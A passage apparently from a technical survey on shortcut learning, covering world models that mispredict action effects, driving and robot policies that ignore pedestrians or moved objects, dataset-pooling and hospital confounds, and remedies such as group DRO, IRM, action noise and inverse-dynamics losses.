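For LeWorldModel, they also compared scores based on predicted endpoints with scores based on the latent vectors of the real endpoints. The rank correlation with physical distance was 0.19 for predicted and 0.63 for real endpoints on Push-T, and 0.46 and 0.98 on Reacher. So the encoder kept much of the information needed to rank the candidates, but prediction lost it. The 30 best candidates under each score shared between 2.6 and 4.1 members on average, depending on the task, while two random lists of 30 would share 3.

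LeWorldModel still solved 89% of Push-T episodes in the planning tests. A likely reason is that earlier search rounds had already discarded the bad candidates, so a poor ranking in the last round had little effect.

On Cube, even the real endpoints gave rank correlations close to zero for all five models. Latent distance to the goal did not track physical distance among these candidates, so a perfect predictor would not have improved the ranking.

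### A readable state with the wrong effects

Vakalis found a more severe failure in LeWorldModel on Cheetah, the simulated runner. In the audit, Vakalis interpreted a predicted effect only if a probe could read the current speed from the latent vectors and detect the changed action's real effect in the latent vectors of real outcomes. Vakalis then compared the prediction with two references: a prediction of no effect, and the effect that the same probe read from the real endpoint.

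Vakalis tested each model in 96 environments, with three starting states and six changes of action in each, and compared predicted and actual effects five steps ahead. The probes and thresholds had been fixed beforehand using 48 other environments. A second task, Finger Spin, uses the spin of a hinged object instead of running speed. The table gives R², which is 1 when the predicted effects are exact and negative when they are less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

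| Task and model | Current state | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 runs) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 runs) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWorldModel's latent vectors on Cheetah contained the runner's speed, yet its predictions of how an action would change that speed were far worse than predicting no change. Over the whole latent vector, the predicted change pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89, so a test that compared whole vectors would have missed the problem. The part of the predicted change that represented speed was almost at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. With c = 0 and g between 1.7 and 2.6, the formula for Q gives values between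 3.9 and 7.8, which correspond to an R² of roughly −2.9 to −6.8.

The probe recovered only 13–20% of the variance in the real effects, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a weak probe alone would probably not produce effects that are consistently too large.

The failures in the other two rows are milder. PreJEPA predicted almost no effect, whereas LeWorldModel exaggerated it. On Finger Spin, one LeWorldModel run failed badly and two predicted part of the effect, although the three runs differed only in their random seed. In all 11 runs, the predicted effect was less accurate than the one read from the real endpoint. The extreme failure is therefore real but not typical of latent world models, or even of LeWorldModel. On another set of Cheetah states, taken from a trained policy, LeWorldModel did not pass the check on real effects, so the audit could not judge its predictions there.

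One possible test that needs no simulator is to train several copies of a model and measure how much their predictions disagree. For the five PreJEPA runs, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the true prediction error on actions from a trained policy, but only 0.03 on random actions. On a wider mix of states and actions, the correlation was 0.78 for three runs of TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for three runs of LeWorldModel. The test would miss a shortcut that all the copies had learned, because they would make the same wrong predictions.

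### Why a coarse measure gives a better result

Vakalis also used a simpler measure, called operator error. A probe reads quantities such as speed from the model's predicted endpoint, and the tester compares them with the real values after the same actions. LeWorldModel did well on Cheetah, with an error of 0.38, against 0.84 for TD-MPC2, a world model that learns from the task's rewards as well as from observations.

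The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the outcome. A runner's speed in five steps depends mostly on its current speed, and a change of action adds a little. Suppose the part due to current speed has a variance of 1 across states, and the part due to the action has a variance of 0.01. Suppose also that a model predicts the first part perfectly, but its response to the action is uncorrelated with the true response and twice as large. Its error then has a variance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The model explains 95% of the variation in speed, but its R² for the effect of the action is 1 − 5 = −4. The finer test takes the difference between two outcomes that began in the same state, which cancels the part the model predicts correctly.

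Some of the gap may also arise because the coarse measure covers several quantities and the audit covers only one. The comparison with TD-MPC2 is also limited, because the two models receive different kinds of input and only one run of each TD-MPC2 variant was available.

Even so, the coarse measure correlated with performance in one set of models. TD-MPC2 comes in five sizes, and on Cheetah the sizes with higher operator error earned lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Their reward-prediction error was small and nearly constant, between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model, with 317 million parameters, had almost the best reward predictions but the worst operator error, and its return collapsed. With only five models, though, a rank correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and all five used the same training recipe.

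### Training data and horizon

Gaggar and colleagues proposed their response error in November 2026 as a general audit of world models. Their test changes only the first action in a sequence and gives more weight to cases where the real effect is large. A score of 1 again means that the model predicts the effect no better than if it had ignored the change. They compared the two peg-insertion predictors, trained on expert demonstrations with and without added noise, in a larger experiment that also included a second task, pushing a cube to a target area, and a third dataset, a sweep over a uniform grid of the workspace. They retrained only the part of TD-MPC2 that predicts the next latent vector, using 100,000 interactions from each dataset.

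| Task and steps ahead | Expert | Expert with noise | Uniform grid | Probe alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 1 | 0.76 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Push, 5 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 2.28 | 0.37 |
| Push, 10 | 0.97 | 1.31 | 3.65 | 0.37 |
| Peg, 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Peg, 5 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 0.19 |
| Peg, 10 | 2.23 | 1.43 | 1.98 | 0.20 |

Adding noise to the actions helped at every horizon on the peg task, as the theory of conditional action variation would predict. On the push task it helped at five steps but hurt at one and ten, so a tester who looked only one step ahead would have rejected the model that was better at five. Scores above 1 usually came from predicted responses two to five times too large, so a model can overestimate the size of a response as well as underestimate it.

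The uniform grid did worst in most rows even though its actions did not follow an expert's habits. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that 100,000 interactions spread over the whole workspace were too sparse to learn from. Varied actions apparently help less when they occur far from the states the task involves.

### Do these measures predict planning success?

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model's accuracy one step ahead does not always correlate with how well an agent performs when it uses the model. A model can be accurate on average but wrong in the few places that matter for the task, while a less accurate model can be right in those places.

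Prediction error is harder to interpret in latent world models, because the encoder defines the units in which it is measured. Min and colleagues describe an extreme case in which LeWorldModel was trained without the term that keeps its latent vectors spread out. Its prediction error fell by more than four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, but its planning success also fell, from 92% to 2% on Push-T, from 88% to 40% on TwoRoom, from 56% to 18% on Reacher and from 74% to 48% on Cube. Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 episodes, but the drop on Push-T is much too large to be noise.

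In models that have not collapsed, the relation between prediction error and planning success is weak rather than reversed. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued training a released LeWorldModel on Push-T for five epochs, with three random seeds. They measured error in physical positions decoded from the predicted latent vectors, so that the encoder couldn't change the units. The first epoch lowered the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The error kept falling after that, but its correlation with success across the 15 later checkpoints was −0.01.

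A ceiling on success does not explain this. In regions where training data were sparse, success began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and ended at 88%. A small benefit could still be hidden, since Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences below about 4 to 7 percentage points. On Cube, the success rate of one unchanged model ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the evaluation seed. Many reported gains in planning are smaller than that. The relation between one-step error and success also differed between tasks. On TwoRoom, cutting one-step error by 93% barely changed success.

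One possible reason for the plateau is that most of the improvement in prediction was in the part that all candidates share. Min and colleagues followed LeWorldModel through ten epochs of its original training on Push-T. The centre error fell by 88% and the response error by only 22%, while the rank correlation between predicted scores and physical distance rose from 0.06 to 0.19.

A better measure might count only the errors that affect the decision. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them, such as the colour of an object, are irrelevant to the task. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with planning success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the six relevant numbers. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded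 in 97% and 37% of episodes. The planner scored states using only the relevant numbers, so errors in the other six could hardly have affected its success. Finding the relevant quantities is harder when nobody has listed them, and an attempt to estimate them from a learned model failed.

Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, directly changed how trained LeWorldModels respond to actions. They approximated each model's predicted change with a linear function of the state and action, then rescaled the remaining, nonlinear part without retraining. Removing this part lowered average success in all nine settings they tried. Halving it in the standard Reacher model raised the prediction error five model steps ahead but also raised success. They then added a constant offset to some versions so that versions with different responses had nearly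 the same error. On Cube, a version with three quarters of the nonlinear response succeeded in 80% of episodes and the full version in 68%. The difference is six episodes out of 50 for one trained model, so it is weak evidence at best.

A stronger response is not always better for planning either. Zhu and colleagues also trained LeWorldModels with a penalty that straightens paths through latent space. On Cube, the penalty reduced the squared size of the one-step response by 83%, and average success rose from 77% to 87%. On Push-T, a weaker penalty reduced the squared size by 52%, and success fell from 95% to 55%. Their explanation is that a small difference between two predicted endpoints changes the planner's scores only if it lies along the line to the goal. The penalty increased the share of the response along that line in both tasks, but on Push-T too little of the response may have remained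 to distinguish candidate plans.

The evidence for response measures would be stronger if improving the response also made planning more successful. Min and colleagues tested this in 72 training runs, some of which used objectives aimed at the response. The response improved most clearly on Reacher, where one objective lowered Q by 8.4%. Planning success there changed by −2.3 points, with an interval from −8.1 to +3.5, and no comparison with ordinary training under the same budget showed a clear gain in planning. An 8% improvement in the response is small, so this null result doesn't rule out a benefit from a larger one.

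Q can be misleading because shrinking a model's responses lowers it. In a preregistered test on 2,048 new Push-T states, Min and colleagues predicted that models trained to keep their responses from shrinking would have a higher Q and still choose better actions. Q was higher at 100 environment steps, as predicted, but lower at 25. The chosen actions looked slightly better at both horizons, though the intervals included zero.

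The test that has best predicted planning success so far is built around the planner's task. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) computes a "plannable range" for each task offline, and predicts a success rate of at least 95% if the range is positive and at most 30% if it is zero. The rule was right for seven of eight additional tasks. The rule applies only to models that score candidates the same way, so it can't show whether a different scoring function would improve planning.

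## Where have shortcuts been found in larger models and in use?

Imitation learning trains a policy to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. Deploying the policy is an intervention, because its actions replace the expert's and determine what it observes next. A policy can therefore match the expert's recorded actions closely but still fail as soon as it takes control.

### Copying the previous action

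de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car whose camera also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy can get a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake until the light is on. This failure is called causal confusion, because the policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause.

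A driving policy that repeats the previous action can still have low held-out error. If the driver starts or stops braking in one frame out of 20, the policy is right in 95% of frames and wrong only in the 5% where the driver made a decision.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea illustrated by the brake light on two control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but the network with the extra input earned less reward when put in control. It either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, it had the lower held-out loss but played worse. The previous action was the only useful information that differed between the two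 networks, so the experiments show that including it caused the worse performance.

The evidence for driving is less direct. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from earlier work in a video-game simulator, in which a policy that received the car's past path had a lower held-out error than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989). But it drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. Copying past actions would explain this, but nobody tested that by changing only the past path.

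*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this copying of past actions as a widespread form of causal confusion in policies that see their own history. Hiding the copied input may not remove the shortcut. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) copied its last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead.

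### Driving policies that barely react to a pedestrian

A driving policy can get competitive scores from the car's own motion and its navigation instructions alone, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested directly whether six released policies use what they see. They took 246 real scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path and made two edits to each:

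- They erased the pedestrian, which should change the plan if the car would otherwise come too close.
- They darkened and tinted the image to look like night, which should not change the plan.

A separate object detector still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images, but in only 8.5% of the erased ones.

The car was standing still in most of the recordings, so the researchers also ran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of the pedestrian's actual path, so seeing the pedestrian should have changed the plan. The policies moved their plans by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). In a related test on another set of scenes, erasing the pedestrian moved the plans less than half as far as darkening the images to look like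 night did. One policy, DiffusionDrive, planned to drive 37% faster in the darkened images.

The edits show that these policies' plans depend very little on the pedestrian, but not what they depend on instead. The test could also understate the response, because it covers plans of only 2.5 seconds and no policy drove the car. Most of the 787 cases also pair images from a stationary car with a speed input of 4 or 8 metres per second, a combination the policies may never have met in training. At the recorded speeds, however, the avoidance rate was the same, at one in 53 cases.

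A policy can look safe for an unrelated reason. DiffusionDrive rarely reached the pedestrian, mainly because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver. A good verbal explanation is also not a reliable sign of good driving. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on causal questions about traffic was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their planned paths.

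### Robots that reach for where the object used to be

Most generalist robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six of these policies on the original tasks and on two kinds of variant from the LIBERO-PRO benchmark. The first kind moves the requested object, usually by swapping it with another object. The second leaves the scene unchanged but requests a different object or action. The table gives success rates as percentages.

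| Policy | Original tasks | Object moved | New instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 |

The first column averages four groups of tasks and the others three, but that can't explain differences of this size.

Zhang and colleagues moved the target object and recorded where each policy first closed the gripper. Five of the six policies almost always closed it at the object's old location. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This test doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction triggered the movement, because both were paired with the same location in training. The researchers therefore also requested a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still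 went to the location from the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The three π models usually went to where the newly requested object had been in its own training scenes, so they were following the instruction without locating the object.

For π0.5, Zhang and colleagues also intervened inside the network. The instruction can influence the movement through two pathways. In one, the parts of the network that process the image read the instruction, which lets them pick out the named object. In the other, the parts that produce the movement read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each pathway in turn, using a stricter count that left out grasps a shortcut could explain:

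- With nothing blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.
- With the image pathway blocked, it reached the object in none.
- With the direct pathway blocked, it reached the object in 64.

On the original scenes, π0.5 still made 199 of 200 reaches successfully with the direct pathway blocked. So π0.5 uses the object's position in the image, but the direct pathway often overrides it with a remembered location. This is unusually good evidence of the cause, although most reaches for the moved object still failed with the direct pathway blocked. π0 behaves similarly, but blocking either pathway never made it reach the moved object. Its attention to the object's name didn't follow the object to its new position, so it may fail to locate the object.

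#### How far do the benchmark scores go?

When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) introduced these variants, policies that scored over 90% on the original tasks fell to 0.0%. They also kept trying to grasp when an unrelated item replaced the target. The table shows some progress since then, mostly for π0.5.

Progress looks much faster on *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which has 10,030 tasks covering seven kinds of change, including camera position, lighting and layout. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares models with scores ranging from 15.6% for the older OpenVLA to 73.2% for LaST₀, a 2026 model. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports 78.4%, with 90.5% on the easiest level and 56.3% on the hardest.

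A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't rule out the remembered-location shortcut. π0.5 completed 85.8% of the LIBERO-Plus layout tasks but only 31.7% of the LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. How far the objects were moved probably explains part of the gap. In a separate test that left the old location empty, π0.5 reached every object moved by less than 20 centimetres, 55% of those moved by 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those moved further. A policy that goes to the old location and corrects its path at the end can pass a test in which objects move only a short distance.

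A low score on a perturbed scene doesn't prove that a policy relies on a shortcut. On *RoboDojo* (2026), most competitive policies lose more than half their performance in randomised scenes. But the objects, layout, clutter, lighting and background all vary in those scenes, and the policies may also have trouble with localisation or fine control.

#### Words and gestures as cues

Some robot policies do almost as well without the instruction as with it. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy that received only images succeeded in 44.6% of episodes on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the policy could usually infer the task from the image. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests for this with a benchmark that gives other feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests,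 π0.5 completed only 12.3% of these.

Other policies respond to a word without using its meaning. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), training examples paired the word "red" with a downward movement, but the test put the red object at the top. GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly for 100% of instructions about position but only 5% of instructions about colour. Guessing would give 50%, so the colour score indicates that the model was following a systematic rule.

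The problem also occurs on physical robots. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 to put a named object in a named container. When they placed another object near the camera on the robot's wrist, the robot reached for that object in 68% of trials. When they made the gripper close on nothing, the robot lifted its arm anyway in 82% of trials. In the demonstrations, a lift had always followed a grasp, so the policy could reproduce them without detecting whether the gripper held anything.

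### Shortcuts that come from pooling datasets

Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this structure creates shortcuts. If one laboratory films only cups, from the left, and another films only spoons, from the right, a policy can identify the task from the camera angle alone.

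They measure the link between a relevant factor u, such as the object, and an irrelevant one v, such as the viewpoint, by their normalised mutual information. This is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no objects and no viewpoints, and in which the two factors are independent within each dataset, it equals

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two datasets, in bits. With one object and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four of each, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the value falls to 1/3. Yet the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an example came from, however varied each dataset is. Only overlap between the datasets can remove that information.

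Greater diversity can even make generalization worse. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a physical arm, using demonstrations of one object filmed from one viewpoint and a second object filmed from another. The robot often ignored the instruction and performed the task that went with the viewpoint. It succeeded on 20% of new combinations. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the shortcut behaviour, which is good evidence that the lack of overlap had caused the shortcut.

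Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled dataset, picked up a can of Coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks came from different component datasets. A shortcut is the inferred cause, but Xing and colleagues didn't determine which feature of the scene triggered the wrong task.

#### Hospitals as a cue for disease

The same effect appeared earlier in medical imaging. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia and about 1% from the other, so a network could predict the disease well by recognising the hospital. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.931 on new images from the same two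 systems and 0.815 on images from a third.

A drop like this could have other causes, such as different equipment, so Zech and colleagues resampled the training data to control how common pneumonia was at each site. When they made it ten times as common at one site as at the other, the score rose on those two sites but not on the third. This shows that a difference in prevalence can cause the shortcut.

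Testing a model at another hospital doesn't always reveal a shortcut. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks trained on positive and negative images from different sources. The networks did much worse on images from elsewhere, but the paper warns that some shortcuts may also work at a new hospital. For example, if both hospitals use a portable scanner for their sickest patients, signs of that scanner will predict disease at both.

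Current work treats shortcut learning as unsolved. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, patient demographics and hospital workflows as sources of shortcuts. Models trained on both images and written reports may have another source, because the images and the reports can each carry traces of where they came from. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) tests for these traces, but cautions that a source label inferred from metadata is not the same as the true hospital.

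### Language models that respond to sentence structure

Language models can use grammatical patterns as shortcuts. If questions about geography tend to have one structure in the training data, a model can guess the subject from that structure and answer without regard to the question's meaning. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies this by keeping a question's grammatical pattern and changing its words, sometimes into nonsense. A model that relies on the pattern may still give the answer to the original question.

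The paper's evidence about what causes the behaviour is strongest for OLMo-2, a family of open models, because the researchers built the link between structure and subject into the training data. They found similar behaviour in GPT-4o, but had no control over its training data, so they could only infer the cause. These models are now old, and the results don't show how common the problem is in current ones.

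### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A sequence model can also learn a rule that is accurate for its training task but useless for a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

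They intervened by changing the task while keeping the physics the same, fine-tuning the model to output the gravitational force on each planet. This force depends only on the masses and the distance. If the model had already represented these quantities, a little extra training should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was a nested cosine of a planet's mass that didn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

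Networks that predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed something similar. After fine-tuning to output the whole board, they often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. Their representations evidently kept the information needed to predict legal moves and lost some other information about the board.

These tests show that the planetary model didn't apply Newton's law, but not what it did instead. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. It had learned this only roughly, so it lacked the accurate distances needed to compute gravity.

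Liu, Sanborn and colleagues then trained transformers on unbinned coordinates and varied how many past positions they could see. A linear probe measured how well their activity encoded the force and the shape of the orbit:

| Past positions visible | Force (R²) | Orbit shape (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given a long history of positions apparently fits an ellipse to them and continues it, as Kepler might have done, while the model given only two positions encodes the force, as Newton's theory requires. The model with the longer history had the lower prediction error, so choosing a model by its error would favour the one that fits an ellipse.

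The ellipse rule works until an intervention changes the orbit. If a passing object pushed the planet onto a new orbit, the earlier positions would not lie on its new ellipse, while the rule based on force would need only positions recorded after the push. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues didn't run this test, and their evidence comes only from probes.

### Do scale and broader data help?

More data helps robots succeed in unfamiliar conditions. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that success on new manipulation tasks rose from 13.4% to 31.1% on one robot as the training data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Training computation wasn't held equal across dataset sizes, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. In *SWAM* (2026), pretraining on video of people and robots raised the best success rate in hard test settings from 34.56% to 59.60%. The survey *Physical AI*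 (2026) finds consistent gains from more varied environments, objects and robots, but no dependable link between a model's loss and its success at controlling a robot.

But a higher success rate doesn't mean that a policy relies less on shortcuts. Liu, Sima and colleagues measured both on their physical robot as they increased the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000:

| Demonstrations | Task success | Went for the distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
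|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% |

Eight times as many demonstrations made the robot much better at its task but hardly reduced its use of the two shortcuts. With 50 trials per test, the small declines in the last two columns could be chance. The shortcuts probably persisted because every new demonstration followed the same pattern, so a policy that always lifts after closing the gripper fit the larger dataset as well as the smaller one. When the researchers varied the camera images, wrote more detailed instructions and added segments of random and failed movements, both kinds of failure were less frequent with 125 demonstrations than with 1,000 ordinary ones.

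The content of the extra data therefore matters more than the amount, at least for these shortcuts. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared adding hours of video from the same range of tasks and scenes with adding hours while also widening that range. Performance improved faster with the wider range, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Similarly, CoinRun agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when training included a small share of exceptions to the shortcut.

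The training data also has to vary in the right way. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on more scenes with a single object raised success in unseen scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. On unseen objects, the same policies could do worse than before the extra training. Training on more objects eventually helped with unseen ones, but one method needed eight objects before it outperformed the original policy.

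Evidence on model size alone is weaker. The largest TD-MPC2 model predicted the effects of actions worst, but that comparison covered only five models. The better results of π0.5 suggest that pretraining can help. π0 and π0.5 started from the same vision-language model and were later fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues found that before this fine-tuning, only π0.5's attention followed moved objects. The two models differ in more than the amount of pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

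## What removes a shortcut, and at what cost?

If a shortcut fits the training data as well as the right rule does, more training on the same data does not push a network to switch. A remedy has to add something that distinguishes the two rules, such as labels for the groups or environments in the data, a wider range of actions, an extra term in the loss, or the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

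### Labels for groups and environments

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a network on its worst group instead of on the average. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, minimise

max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g],

where ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It multiplies that weight by e^(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. Even a tiny group, such as waterbirds on land, therefore gains weight for as long as the network gets its images wrong.

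Group DRO can fail when a large network fits every training image, because the loss is then near zero in all four groups and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with either a strong penalty on the network's weights or early stopping. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training.

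Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, uses labels for environments instead of groups. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* in 2019. The idea is to find a representation for which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. This is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice they minimise

Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ(f) is the loss of the network f in environment e and w multiplies all its scores. This is the derivative that Creager and colleagues' environment inference makes large when it splits the data. IRM trains a network to bring it close to zero, its value when the scores have the best scale for each environment.

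In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. For a network that uses only shape, scores of ±1.10 minimise the loss in both environments, so its penalty is zero. A network that uses only colour has its lowest average loss at scores of ±1.73. These are too small for the first environment and too large for the second, so its derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087. Colour still gives the lower ordinary loss, so λ has to be nearly 20 before the shape network has the lower total.

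#### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski objected in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that a network can pass this test and still use spurious features. Suppose two spurious features average 3 and 1 for positive examples in one environment, and 1 and 3 in the other. The averages for negative examples have the opposite sign, and the spread is the same everywhere. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for positive examples in both environments, so it looks exactly like a core feature. In a new environment where the averages for positive examples are −3 and −1, a classifier that uses the sum gets most answers wrong.

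A third training environment would usually expose this particular sum. In the linear model that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. A photograph's background may contain many such features. For nonlinear networks, they show that a solution can almost satisfy the IRM penalty and still behave like an ordinarily trained network on data unlike the training environments.

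Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers behind IRM, raised a more practical objection in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also from 2020. They tuned every method the same way on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods designed for several environments, including IRM and group DRO. This doesn't contradict the gains on Waterbirds, because their benchmark measures average accuracy in a new environment, and many of its environments differ in visual style, as photographs differ from sketches.

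"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" points out that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On Colored MNIST, a network that relies on colour scores 85% on held-out images from the training environments, while one that relies on shape scores 75%. A developer who picks the penalty weight λ by held-out accuracy will pick a value that leaves the colour shortcut in place.

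By 2025, much of the work on standard image benchmarks used group labels for last-layer retraining, which takes less computation and, again, depends on balanced groups. So on these benchmarks, information about groups seems to matter more than the objective that uses it. Both objections to IRM remain unresolved, and shortcuts were still an open problem in medical imaging in 2026.

### More varied actions

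A world model can't learn from labels what an action does if that action is missing from the log. Someone has to take the action, which means worse behaviour during data collection.

In the one-number environment z′ = 0.2z + 0.6a + noise, the behaviour policy is a = 0.5z + ση and the environment's noise has a variance of 0.25. The table shows how many transitions a linear regression needs to estimate the action's effect with a standard error of one tenth of its true size, and how widely the state ranges while the policy collects them.

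| Action noise σ | Transitions needed | Standard deviation of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 770 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 70 | 0.90 |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the data requirement by a factor of nine and widens the state's range by only 6%. Raising it further to 1 saves far fewer transitions and widens the range by about 50%. A little exploration is therefore worthwhile here, as one would expect if errors on other actions can grow in proportion to 1/σ². It may not be worthwhile near a pedestrian or a fragile object, where a single unusual action can do serious harm.

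The extra actions also have to occur in states that matter for the task. This is probably why Gaggar and colleagues got better results from noisy expert demonstrations than from a uniform sweep of the workspace.

### Losses that make the action matter

A developer who can't collect new data can still change the loss so that the model has to use its action input.

#### Recovering the action from two frames

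The Sensorimotor World Model, which planned as well on Avoid-T as on Push-T, uses an inverse-dynamics loss. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a small network h to recover the logged action from the latent vectors of two consecutive frames. They minimise

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖h(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

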